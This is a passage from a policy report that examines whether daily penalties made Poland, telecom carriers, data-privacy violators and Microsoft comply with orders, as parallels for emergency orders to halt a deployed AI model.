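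Poland replied that stopping the mine would force the power station to shut down irreversibly and endanger the country's electricity supply. The vice-president answered that Poland had not substantiated its claim that the shutdown would be irreversible, and that grid operators could make up for the loss of a power station. She also treated lost jobs as a financial harm that money could repair.

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
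|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2021 | The vice-president orders Poland to stop mining at once | 0 |
| 24 May 2021 | Poland says that it will not close the mine | 3 |
| 20 September 2021 | The vice-president adds a penalty of €500,000 a day | 122 |
| 3 February 2022 | Poland and the Czech Republic settle | 258 |
| 4 February 2022 | The Court removes the case from its register, which ends the penalty | 259 |
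| 7 February 2022 | The Commission announces the first deduction from Poland's EU funds, about €15 million | 262 |
| 16 May 2022 | The Commission issues its fifth and last deduction decision | 360 |

Poland kept mining throughout, and its government's position hardly changed when the penalty started. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki said Poland had no plans to stop the mine or the power station (TVN24, *Morawiecki*), and a deputy justice minister wrote, "You won't get a penny" (bne IntelliNews, *Polish government outraged by CJEU fine over lignite mine*). Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the debt from money the EU owed Poland. The total was €68.5 million, or 137 days at €500,000 a day (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty*, 2024).

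The first deduction came four days after the settlement, so Poland lost no money to the penalty while the order was in force. The threat was credible because the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that it would add interest to the unpaid sums and recover them through deductions. Sinkevičius also wrote, in *Answer given by Mr Sinkevičius on behalf of the European Commission*, that the Commission saw no need for other measures at that stage.

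The daily penalty was too low, given what Poland thought was at stake. DW's *Poland defies EU top court order to close coal mine* (2021) reports that PGE's deputy head told a parliamentary commission that closing the mine and the power station would cost about 13.5 billion zlotys (€3 billion). At €500,000 a day, the penalty would have taken 6,000 days, more than 16 years, to reach that sum. PGE had an interest in giving a high figure, and its estimate was for a permanent closure, while the order was temporary. But even if the true cost was a tenth of PGE's estimate, the penalty would have taken 600 days to match it, and the dispute ended after 258.

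The power station produced more than 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to S&P Global (2021), or about 19,000 megawatt-hours a day, so the penalty came to roughly €26 per megawatt-hour. A government that believed up to 7% of its electricity was at risk could treat the penalty as an extra fuel cost.

Poland settled the dispute by agreeing to pay the Czech Republic €45 million and build an underground barrier against water loss, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines* (2024). The penalty may have made Poland more willing to settle, since the debt was growing by €15 million a month. The main case was also going badly for Poland, and the Court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, published an opinion against it on the day of the settlement. The daily charge did not, however, achieve its stated purpose of stopping the mine.

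Poland then spent four years trying to recover the money, arguing that the settlement had cancelled the penalty from the start. The EU's General Court rejected this argument on 29 May 2024. In July 2025 another adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, sided with Poland (MLex, 2025). But on 22 January 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Poland's appeal. It held that a judge can lift a daily penalty only for the future, and that a settlement between the parties cannot cancel the amount already accrued (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026).

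The ruling ended the dispute over the €68.5 million, but the mining continued. Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o Turów nie jest zakończony. Kluczowa decyzja dopiero przed PGE* (July 2026) reported that PGE was mining lawfully under a permit that runs to 2044, though a challenge to its environmental approval was still before Poland's highest administrative court.

### Turów as a parallel for halting a running system

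Turów was a working mine that other people relied on, whereas only the local authorities that used the tip at Kouroupitos defended it. This makes Turów the closest older parallel to an emergency order to halt an AI model already in use. The judge issued the order before a full hearing, on evidence that only had to be convincing at first sight, because waiting could have caused irreversible harm. The order took effect immediately. The operator's side answered that a sudden stop would also do irreversible damage and hurt millions of customers. A developer whose model runs inside hospitals, banks or power companies could make the same argument.

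The original order carried no daily penalty, so Poland could ignore it for 122 days without accruing any debt. The Czech Republic had to return to the Court and show that Poland had disobeyed. This was easy because anyone could see the open-cast mine operating, whereas outsiders cannot see a model running on a firm's own servers.

States differ from firms in ways that affect how far this result applies to firms. The Polish government paid the penalty, so PGE, which ran the mine and sold the electricity, bore no direct cost. With a private developer, the payer and the operator are normally the same. A government can also gain votes by defying a foreign court, and support for the dispute extended beyond one party. Notes from Poland reported that Donald Tusk's more pro-EU government, which took office in December 2023, continued the legal fight. Managers answer to shareholders, who are less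 likely to reward them for an expensive stand on principle.

The Court also had few other ways to make Poland comply. It could not send officers to close the mine, withdraw a licence or jail a minister. A national court or regulator may be able to freeze a firm's bank accounts, revoke its permits or hold its managers personally responsible. A firm can also go bankrupt, which a state cannot do in the same way. These differences suggest that a similar penalty would put more pressure on a company.

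The European Commission could collect Poland's fines by keeping some of the money it owed Poland, without finding assets or suing. Few regulators owe a technology firm anything, so a court that fined a foreign AI developer would have to collect another way.

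## Did per-day fines make telecom companies comply?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, wireless and broadcasting companies in the United States, can count each day of a violation when it calculates a fine. In 2024 it used this method to fine AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data, five years after both had stopped selling it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can impose a penalty meant to force a company to comply, as it did on the message board 4chan in 2025.

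### From the notice to the jury

US law gives the FCC two routes to a fine, which the statute calls a forfeiture. One is a formal hearing, which the FCC does not use in practice, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The usual route has four steps:

1. The FCC sends the firm a notice of apparent liability, which lists the rules it believes the firm broke and the facts behind the charge.
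2. The firm explains in writing why it should not have to pay.
3. The FCC cancels, reduces or confirms the fine. If it still wants money, it issues a forfeiture order.
4. If the firm doesn't pay, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which has five years from the order to sue and may choose not to. If it does sue, the court tries the whole case afresh, and the firm can insist on a jury.

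A firm that wants a quicker answer can pay the fine and ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The court decides without a jury, using the FCC's record.

Congress set the maximum fine for a telephone company at $100,000 for each day of a continuing violation, up to a total of $1 million for any single act or failure to act. By the time of the location-data cases, inflation adjustments had raised these amounts to $204,892 and $2,048,915. A firm fined the daily maximum would reach the total cap on the tenth day.

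The law also does not let the fine for the violations in a notice increase after the FCC sends it, as the agency explained when it announced the carriers' fines. A firm can therefore spend years contesting a notice without adding to that fine.

### How the FCC reached $57 million and $47 million

AT&T and Verizon sold access to their customers' locations through two intermediaries, LocationSmart and Zumigo, which resold it to companies that offered services such as roadside assistance. Those companies were supposed to obtain each customer's consent. On 10 May 2018 the *New York Times* reported that one of them, Securus, was letting law enforcement officers locate phones without checking that they had legal authority. A Missouri sheriff, Cory Hutcheson, had tracked hundreds of people by uploading papers such as his health insurance policy in place of a warrant.

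Hutcheson's searches were too old for the FCC to punish, so it fined the carriers for leaving the system running afterwards. It treated each company that still had access as a separate violation. For each one, it charged the carrier nothing for the first 30 days after the article, $40,000 for the next day, and $2,500 for every further day until the carrier cut that company off.

Verizon's fine is easier to reconstruct because Verizon closed access on only two dates. The figures below are calculated from the rates and dates in the FCC's *In the Matter of Verizon Communications* (2024).

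| Verizon ended access on | Companies | Days charged | Charge per company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2018 | 58 | 174 | $472,500 | $27,405,000 |
| 30 March 2019 | 5 | 294 | $772,500 | $3,862,500 |
| Both dates | 63 | | | $31,267,500 |
| Increase of 50% | | | | $15,633,750 |
| Fine | | | | $46,901,250 |

The FCC had counted 65 companies in its notice, but Verizon showed that two of them had never connected to the system, so the FCC reduced the fine by $1,417,500.

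AT&T had 84 such companies, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T, Inc* (2024). First-day fines totaled $3.36 million. The base fine of $45,812,500 implies another 16,981 days at $2,500 each, or about 202 days per company. The FCC then added 25%, bringing the total to $57,265,625. It justified both increases by citing the seriousness of the conduct, the harm it made possible and the size of the carriers, which a small fine would not deter.

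The number of violations mattered far more than the number of days. AT&T argued that it had committed at most one continuing violation, a failure to have reasonable safeguards, so the cap limited its fine to $2,048,915, about a twenty-eighth of what the FCC charged. The FCC answered that each company had gotten the data through its own chain of contracts, for a purpose that AT&T had approved separately. It called its method conservative because it could have counted AT&T's tens of millions of subscribers instead. The maximum fine for 84 violations would have been $172 million.

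Two of the five commissioners dissented. One objected, in a statement published with the order, that the FCC could now find as many violations as it chose in a single failure. The commissioner cited the earlier TerraCom case, in which the FCC had treated some 305,000 exposed customer records as separate violations. No court had tested that method, because TerraCom settled.

This flexibility helps the FCC reach a large total, but it weakens the daily pressure on a firm. While all 84 companies had access, each further day added $262,500 to AT&T's eventual fine. AT&T couldn't have known this in 2018, because the FCC first announced the rate and the count in its notice of February 2020. Neither carrier heard of the 30-day grace period until 20 months after it had ended.

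### The carriers stopped before the FCC acted

| Date | Event | Days since the article |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2018 | The *New York Times* reports on Securus | 0 |
| 12 June 2018 | Verizon tells both intermediaries that it will end their contracts | 33 |
| 30 November 2018 | Verizon cuts off all but LocationSmart and four roadside-assistance companies | 204 |
| 10 January 2019 | AT&T announces that it will close its whole programme | 245 |
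| 29 March 2019 | AT&T ends the last access | 323 |
| 30 March 2019 | Verizon ends the last access | 324 |
| 28 February 2020 | The FCC sends its notices | 659 |
| 29 April 2024 | The FCC issues the forfeiture orders | 2,181 |
| 4 June 2026 | The Supreme Court rules | 2,947 |

The practice ended 11 months before the notices and five years before the orders, so the fines cannot have caused the change. The FCC never ordered either carrier to stop, so there is no compliance time to measure.

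Press reports had a more visible effect. Verizon had Securus cut off the day after the first article, and AT&T did the same that month. AT&T still planned to keep some location services, with better consent checks. On 8 January 2019, the news site Motherboard reported that people in the bail bonds industry were buying and reselling customers' locations, and AT&T gave up that plan two days later.

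The threat of a fine may have helped. FCC staff were already investigating in 2018, and both carriers answered their questions that autumn. But if the carriers feared a daily fine, they still did not hurry. AT&T let 10 companies keep their access until February 2019, and Verizon kept its roadside-assistance partners for four months after cutting off nearly everyone else.

### FCC v. AT&T: an order that nobody has to obey

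Both carriers paid and then appealed. They argued that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury trial in civil suits. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court had relied on that amendment to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fines for fraud in its own proceedings. One appeals court agreed with AT&T and overturned its fine, while another rejected Verizon's challenge.

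On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by 8 votes to 1. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the carriers had not lost their right to a jury, because a forfeiture order creates no duty to pay. The FCC cannot seize a firm's assets or place a lien on its property. A firm that doesn't pay owes no interest or further penalty. The FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the firm in other proceedings, although it may examine the underlying facts again. If the Justice Department sues, it has to prove the whole case to the jury as if the FCC had made no findings.

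The ruling makes an FCC fine cheap to ignore in financial terms. Suppose a firm in AT&T's position refuses to pay a $57.3 million fine. It sees a 50% chance that the Justice Department will sue and a 70% chance that the government would then win, with payment five years away. If the firm earns 10% a year on its money, the fine's expected cost today is about $12.4 million. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to that, but another month of refusal would not increase the fine.

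Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed that the government needed a jury trial before it could force the two carriers to pay, but he objected that the Court left them without relief. The FCC had ordered them to pay within 30 days and had argued in the same orders that it didn't need a jury. Thomas wrote that the FCC took the position that the orders were not binding only after it had collected more than $100 million from the carriers. He would have let them start again with a correct understanding of the law.

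He slightly overstates the change. In the AT&T order, the FCC had also written that AT&T was entitled to a new trial "before it can be required to pay the forfeiture". Still, a firm that read both passages had good reason to be confused, and some lower courts had held that a firm could dispute only the facts at such a trial and had to accept the FCC's reading of the law. The majority did not say whether the carriers could recover their money. By August 2026, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile were asking judges for refunds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Seeking Refund on FCC Location Data Fine* (2026).

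### Did the FCC win?

In *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Agencies' Authority to Protect the Public*, the environmental law group Earthjustice welcomed the ruling as a decisive defence of federal enforcement. Advocates told the Associated Press in *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* (2026) that a win for the carriers could have affected much more than telecoms. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) cites a brief's count of at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures.

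Other readers thought the carriers had lost the case but won on the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, presented the decision as one defeat for conservatives in a longer fight that they are winning. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), called it a qualified victory for the FCC because the Justice Department now has a larger role in enforcement.

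Firms may now refuse to pay more often, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department might decline some of the resulting cases because it lacks staff or has other priorities. In *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that few carriers had ever refused to pay and waited for a trial, a choice that is now safer. But they thought the FCC kept considerable leverage, because it can still put a firm through a long investigation, publish findings against it and leave it facing an expensive trial.

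That leverage may be enough to bring firms to a settlement, but it is much less useful for stopping conduct quickly, because it doesn't grow with each day of disobedience.

### Who pays an FCC fine

AT&T and Verizon paid, though it turned out they didn't have to. They need FCC licences to use the airwaves, and their lawyers told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator".

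Illegal robocallers have much less to lose. In March 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, about 0.003%. The Federal Trade Commission, which also pursues illegal telemarketers, had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had won since 2004, about 8%.

These robocall figures are more than seven years old and include many small operators who had hidden their money or had none. The FCC also counted robocall violations by the call, so the figures are not evidence about daily rates. They do show how low the chance of payment, *p*, can fall when a firm doesn't need the regulator's goodwill and the regulator has to rely on another department to sue.

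Even a successful suit to enforce a fine can take years. In January 2021 the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9.9 million for thousands of robocalls that displayed false caller numbers. The Justice Department sued him later that year and announced a judgment for the full amount in March 2024, more than three years after the fine. The government still had to collect the money.

### Ofcom's daily penalties

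Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires websites to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If the firm still has not complied, Ofcom can add a daily penalty, which is coercive, unlike the FCC's per-day sums.

On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, a US message board, £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. It added a penalty of £100 a day from the next day until 4chan answered, for at most 60 days, up to a maximum of £6,000. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. 4chan had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August, arguing that the regulator had no authority over an American company.

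The penalty was trivial, but a larger one might not have worked either, because 4chan is a US company with no British assets. It also had a principled reason to refuse, since answering Ofcom would have meant accepting its authority. The case is therefore better evidence about where daily penalties can be enforced than about how large they need to be.

In December 2025, Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. It gave the company 72 hours to install effective checks or pay a further £1,000 a day. The deadline was short enough for an urgent order, but the daily penalty was so small that it would have taken 1,000 days to equal the original fine.

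Several file-sharing services blocked visitors from the United Kingdom once Ofcom began investigating them, before they faced any daily penalty. A site that earns little in a country loses little by blocking it, so their daily gain from staying, *g*, was probably already low.

When a firm refuses, Ofcom can take the stronger step of asking a court to order advertising and payment companies to stop serving its site, or internet providers to block it. These companies do have British operations to protect, so the court can act against the site without collecting anything from its owner.

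## Did daily penalties make firms obey data protection authorities?

European courts and data protection authorities have threatened technology firms with daily penalties since at least 2015, and the results have varied widely. Google and Facebook changed their cookie screens after French orders, but the facial recognition company Clearview AI ignored a French order that carried the same penalty. Meta, as Facebook's parent is now called, kept running its disputed advertising in Norway while a daily charge accrued. In Belgium, it complied with one order but then fought a second for years.

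### Where the power comes from

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, lets an authority order a firm to change or stop its use of personal data, as some authorities have done with AI chatbots. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for disobeying an order. It sets no daily penalty, but each country may give its authority extra powers.

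France lets its authority, the CNIL, charge up to €100,000 for each day of delay. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, has a daily penalty in its own data protection act. The Dutch and Belgian authorities can also impose one. Irish law gives the Irish authority no such power, even though that authority takes the lead on Google's and Meta's cross-border data use. It does so under the GDPR's one-stop shop rule, which gives the lead to the authority in the country of a firm's main EU base, and both firms have that base in Ireland.

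An authority outside Ireland therefore has to bypass the one-stop shop before it can impose daily penalties on either firm. The CNIL relied on French cookie rules, which come from an older EU directive that the one-stop shop doesn't cover. The Norwegian authority used the GDPR's emergency procedure, and the Belgian authority went to court.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027. It sets deadlines for cross-border investigations and rules for how authorities cooperate, but it adds no daily penalty. The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate, says it adopted guidelines in September 2026 on how fines relate to the GDPR's other corrective powers, but guidelines can't give an authority a power that its national law lacks.

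### France: three rounds of cookie orders

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to choose advertisements. French law requires the visitor's consent to advertising cookies. CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) describes a campaign that began with guidelines in 2019 and led to sanctions from 2020. In three decisions, CNIL threatened Google with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and one of those decisions applied the same threat to Facebook.

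| Decision | What the firm had to do | Fine | Time allowed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2020 | Google: explain its advertising cookies on google.fr and how to refuse them | €100 million | 3 months | The CNIL closed the order at the end of April 2021 |
| 31 December 2021 | Google and Facebook: make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them | €150 million and €60 million | 3 months | Google announced a "reject all" button in April 2022; the CNIL closed the Facebook order in July 2022 |
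| 1 September 2025 | Google: stop showing ads between Gmail messages without consent, and get valid consent to cookies when people create accounts | €325 million | 6 months | The six months ended around the start of March 2026 |

Compliance took just under five months in the first case and a little over six in Facebook's, counted from the decision until the CNIL closed the file. Both figures include the time the CNIL needed to check compliance. Google added its button at about the end of the three penalty-free months, which is when the delay rule predicts that a firm will obey.

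The required changes were cheap to make. CNIL's *Cookies* (2025) says the second round concerned a design on facebook.com, google.fr and youtube.com that made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Each firm could fix this by adding one button. Some users would then refuse, and advertisements shown to them would earn less, but the sites could still show advertisements to everyone.

It is harder to say how much the daily penalty contributed. Each firm had just received a large fine and could expect another if it disobeyed. The CNIL's investigation had also already prompted Google to stop placing advertising cookies automatically on google.fr in September 2020, before the first decision. The order dealt with the remaining problem, an information banner that the CNIL found inadequate. Google also contested the CNIL's authority over cookies and lost in France's highest administrative court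 in January 2022.

The 2025 order affects more of Google's revenue. According to Lewis Silkin's *When the cookie crumbles* (2025), the breach affected 74 million Gmail accounts, and 53 million users had seen the advertisements among their emails. CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* gives the daily penalty as €100,000 each for Google's US and Irish companies. The total of €200,000 a day is about 0.4 cents for each of the 53 million users. If the advertisements earn Google more than about €1.40 per user per year, the daily penalty alone would not make it worth removing them.

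Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, or roughly $960 million a day, so the two charges together come to about 0.02% of its daily revenue. EU competition law, which caps daily penalties at 5% of daily revenue, would allow about $48 million a day. At €200,000 a day, Google would have to disobey for almost four and a half years before the penalties matched its €325 million fine.

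Google said it was reviewing the decision and had already improved how it presents Gmail advertisements and the choice between types of advertising, CPO Magazine reported. Only a closing decision like those of 2021 and 2022 would establish that Google met the deadline. Even if it did, the CNIL has had to sanction Google over cookies three times in five years. Each daily penalty covered only the faults named in its order, so it put no pressure on Google to correct others.

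### Clearview AI: €5.2 million and no reply

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public websites and sells police a search engine that matches them. It has no office in the EU and therefore no lead authority there, so any national authority can act against it. In November 2021 the CNIL gave it two months to stop using the data of people in France, but Clearview did not answer.

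On 17 October 2022 the CNIL's sanctions committee fined Clearview AI €20 million, the highest fixed amount that the GDPR allows (CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2022-019 du 17 octobre 2022*, 2022). It ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, answer their requests to see their data, and then delete the data. Clearview again had two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay (IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*).

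The company sent no proof of compliance, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*, and on 13 April 2023, 178 days after the order, the committee found that it had not obeyed. The committee set the penalty due at €5.2 million, or 52 days' worth. Counted from the date of the decision, the two-month deadline ended on 17 December, 117 days before the finding. Such a deadline normally runs from service, which can take time with a company overseas, so this may explain part of the difference.

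Clearview had not paid the original €20 million by then, and it maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it (CPO Magazine's *Overdue Data Protection Fine for Clearview AI Facial Recognition Software*). Neither Clearview nor the CNIL has announced a payment since. Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said that nobody could tell from a public photograph whether a person was French, so deleting French residents' data was impossible. If that is true, obeying the French order would have meant giving up much more than French residents' data.

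The Dutch authority tried again in September 2024, with a €30.5 million fine and further penalties of up to €5.1 million if Clearview did not stop. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable, and American states' laws on recognising foreign judgments do generally exclude fines and penalties. The Dutch authority said it was also investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. That would reach people who may travel to Europe, where the company has nothing.

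### Norway: a penalty that the regulator had no power to impose

Meta's business depends on behavioural advertising, which means choosing advertisements for people based on what they do online. On 31 December 2022 the Irish authority decided that Meta could not use its contract with users to justify this, and gave it three months to find a lawful basis. The order carried no daily penalty. According to EDPB's *Hurtig bindende afgørelse 01/2023* (2023), Meta switched most of the processing to a different legal justification, its own "legitimate interest", on 5 April 2023, the day the deadline expired, and continued the behavioural advertising.

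Several national authorities told the Irish authority that this did not satisfy the order. Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, asked for a temporary ban in May, and the Irish authority declined in June. Datatilsynet then used the GDPR's emergency procedure, which lets a national authority act alone on its own territory for up to three months.

| Date in 2023–24 | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
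| 14 July | Datatilsynet bans behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram in Norway on the two disputed legal bases | 0 |
| 4 August | The grace period ends; Meta tells Datatilsynet it has complied and asks an Oslo court to block the ban | 21 |
| 7 August | Datatilsynet sets a penalty of 1 million kroner a day | 24 |
| 14 August | The penalty starts | 31 |
| 25 August | Datatilsynet refuses to suspend it | 42 |
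| 6 September | The Oslo court rejects Meta's request | 54 |
| 27 October | The EDPB instructs Ireland to ban the practice across the European Economic Area | 105 |
| 3 November | The Norwegian ban and the penalty expire | 112 |
| 10 November | Ireland adopts the wider ban | 119 |
| 20 June 2024 | Norway's Privacy Appeals Board annuls the penalty | 342 |

Meta did make a concession at the beginning of August, promising to ask users in Europe for consent. But it did so before Datatilsynet imposed the penalty, and soon after two larger setbacks. On 4 July the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against Meta in a German case about the same kind of data use, and on 11 July the Irish authority had provisionally found that Meta was still in breach. Datatilsynet's Tobias Judin welcomed the promise but objected that data "continues to be processed unlawfully in the interim" (The Local, *Norway to fine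 Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day*, 2023). Datatilsynet started the daily charge for that reason.

The fine then ran until the ban ended, without stopping the advertising. ITPro's *Meta faces $100,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads* put the maximum bill at 81 million kroner, about $8 million. More than 80% of Norwegian adults, some 3.5 million people, had Facebook accounts, so the penalty came to less than 3 cents a day per user. Meta reported revenue of about $19 per European Facebook user that quarter, or 21 cents a day. Paying the fine was cheaper if switching to less personal advertisements would have cost Meta more than about 13% of that revenue, before counting Instagram. This threshold is rough because Norwegians are probably more valuable to advertisers than the average European.

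Meta also had reason to doubt that it would ever pay. An Oslo court refused its request for a temporary injunction, which Datatilsynet called "a big victory for privacy" (BusinessLIVE (2023)). But on 18 August the Irish authority, which had the lead, confirmed that Meta had not shown compliance and proposed letting the company try relying on consent before enforcing anything.

The wider ban probably mattered more. The EDPB told Ireland to act within two weeks, and the ban was to take effect one week after Meta was notified (EDPB (2023)). It applied in 30 countries, and Meta risked a turnover-based fine if it did not comply. In the week the EDPB's decision became public, Meta announced that Europeans could pay for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements or use them free with personalised ones, as European Interest's *EU gets “Meta-physical” in bid to tighten personal data safeguards*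 reported. Meta treated choosing the free option as consent, but the EDPB advised in April 2024 that large platforms could not, in most cases, get valid consent by offering only those two options. It is therefore doubtful that Meta had complied even then, although it had dropped the justification that the Norwegian ban targeted.

The Privacy Appeals Board, which hears complaints against Datatilsynet, annulled the whole accrued penalty. It decided that the section of Norwegian law on daily penalties covered only cases without a cross-border element, and not an emergency decision under the GDPR. According to the board's annual report, Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), nothing in the preparatory papers suggested that the government had meant to create a power to impose daily penalties in such cases, and the act did not settle who could hear an appeal against the use of that power.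 The board thought a penalty needed clearer legal authority. It also awarded Meta's Irish and Norwegian companies 1,911,936 kroner each for their legal costs, so Norway owed Meta about 3.8 million kroner.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy Board ruling stating that DPA cannot impose daily fines* notes that the ban itself was unaffected. The board raised the gap in the law with the justice ministry in October 2024. Until parliament closes that gap, Datatilsynet can issue an emergency ban against a foreign platform but cannot fine it for each day it disobeys.

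### Belgium: the same rate, twice

The Belgian dispute concerned a cookie that Facebook placed in people's browsers, including those of people who had never joined.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2015 | The Belgian Privacy Commission urges Facebook to change its tracking |
| 9 November 2015 | A Brussels judge gives Facebook 48 hours to stop tracking people without accounts, or pay €250,000 a day |
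| Early December 2015 | Facebook stops setting the cookie for these people and makes Belgians log in to see its pages |
| 29 June 2016 | The Brussels appeal court overturns the order |
| 16 February 2018 | A Brussels court issues a broader order at €250,000 a day, capped at €100 million |
| 8 May 2019 | The appeal court refers questions to the EU's Court of Justice |
| 15 June 2021 | The Court of Justice rules in case C-645/19 |

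Facebook complied with the first order in about a month, the fastest response in these cases, while appealing against it. It won the appeal when the court found that the Belgian regulator had no jurisdiction over Facebook Inc., the American parent (Al Arabiya's *Facebook wins privacy case against Belgian data protection authority* (2016)). Obeying had done little harm, since people without accounts saw few of Facebook's advertisements, and much of that harm fell on Belgians who could no longer read public pages without joining.

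The 2018 order kept the daily rate but required more of Facebook. It covered the company's tracking of Belgians on other websites, whether or not they had accounts, through cookies, "like" buttons and invisible images called pixels (SCL's *CJEU sets out rules for exercising national supervisory authorities’ powers* (2021)). Facebook also had to destroy the data it had collected unlawfully, which its advertising business relied on. The company told Tom's Hardware that it would appeal (*Facebook Loses Belgium Privacy Lawsuit*). The cap on the penalty, reported in IAPP's *Brussels court*, equalled 400 days of charges. If the penalty had run from the day of judgment, it would have reached the cap in March 2019, before the appeal court sent its questions to the EU Court of Justice.

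By then the GDPR had replaced the old rules, and Facebook argued that only the Irish authority could now pursue it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2021) rejected that as a general rule. An authority that isn't the lead may still take a firm to court if the GDPR gives it power over the breach, for example in an emergency or a purely local matter, and if it has followed the cooperation procedures. The Belgian suit could continue under the older law for conduct before May 2018.

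The top EU court's ruling was a partial victory for the regulator and came 1,215 days after the order. Meyer expected it to end the six-year argument and lead to more cases against large technology firms (*In Facebook case, top EU court opens floodgates for more GDPR suits*, 2021). The regulator still had to return to the Brussels appeal court, where its case remained pending, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Facebook case* (2021).

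Courts in the same city issued both orders against Facebook, with the same daily penalty, so the daily rate can't explain the different outcomes. The value of the conduct and the strength of Facebook's legal argument both differed, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Reach, size and the cost of obeying

Clearview did not obey before Google, even though a penalty of €100,000 a day, or €36.5 million a year, is ruinous for a start-up and negligible for Google. Under the delay rule, Clearview's chance of paying, *p*, was close to zero, so no daily rate would have been enough. But Google has staff, offices and advertising customers in France, and it would face the CNIL again.

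Among firms that the authorities could reach, the cost of obeying seems to have mattered more than the size of the daily penalty. In France, Meta faced €100,000 a day over a button, which it added. In Norway, it faced about €85,000 a day over advertising, its main source of income, and kept the advertising. The Norwegian penalty was some ten times heavier per inhabitant, since France has about 12 times as many people. The French order also came with a €60 million fine and rested on firmer law, which may account for some of the difference.

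Facebook had 48 hours to comply in Belgium and altered its service within a month. In France, Google and Facebook had three months to add a button. Google announced one as the three months ran out, and Facebook's case stayed open until July. The engineering was probably no harder in France than in Belgium, so the longer grace period is the more likely reason that the French changes took until spring.

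## Did daily penalties make dominant technology firms obey antitrust orders?

Dominant technology firms have obeyed antitrust orders backed by daily penalties, but slowly. Microsoft took 1,307 days to satisfy a European Commission order, and Apple took 291 days to satisfy a Dutch one. An antitrust order often requires a firm to deal with its rivals on fair terms. The firm drafts the terms, the regulator judges them, and each inadequate draft can add months. Compliance was easier to check with the French cookie orders, which Google and Facebook could obey by adding a button that anyone could see.

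### Microsoft: an order to share information

On 24 March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems by bundling its media player with Windows and by refusing, since October 1998, to give rivals the information they needed to make their office servers work smoothly with Windows PCs. These servers handle files, printing and user accounts, and exchange messages with PCs under technical rules called protocols. Only Microsoft had the full specifications for these protocols.

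The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million. It gave the company 90 days to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player and 120 days to disclose the interoperability information, according to the case study *Microsoft's European Union Court Battle* (2012). The specifications had to be "complete and accurate", and Microsoft had to license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". The order set no price. Microsoft could charge for real innovation but not for what the Commission called strategic value, meaning the extra that rivals would pay because nearly every office already ran Windows.

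The European Commission's 2004 order to Microsoft also carried no daily penalty. According to the chronology in the Commission's penalty decision of February 2008, Microsoft argued in October 2004 that it did not have to send the Commission the technical documentation. In March 2005 it declared itself in full compliance and offered in the same letter to change its licences. That May its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, proposed sorting the protocols into silver, gold and platinum tiers. Microsoft sent five more sets of revised agreements between August and October, and the Commission threatened a daily penalty in November.

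| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2004 | The Commission orders Microsoft to share the information | 0 |
| 22 December 2004 | The president of the EU's Court of First Instance refuses to suspend the order | 273 |
| 10 November 2005 | The Commission threatens €2 million a day unless Microsoft complies by 15 December | 596 |
| 16 December 2005 | First day charged | 632 |
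| 12 July 2006 | The Commission sets a first penalty of €280.5 million and raises the rate to €3 million a day from 1 August | 840 |
| 17 September 2007 | The Court of First Instance upholds the 2004 order | 1,272 |
| 22 October 2007 | Microsoft offers terms that the Commission accepts | 1,307 |
| 27 February 2008 | The Commission sets a second penalty of €899 million | 1,435 |
| 27 June 2012 | The court, by now called the General Court, cuts the second penalty to €860 million | 3,017 |

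### The daily arithmetic

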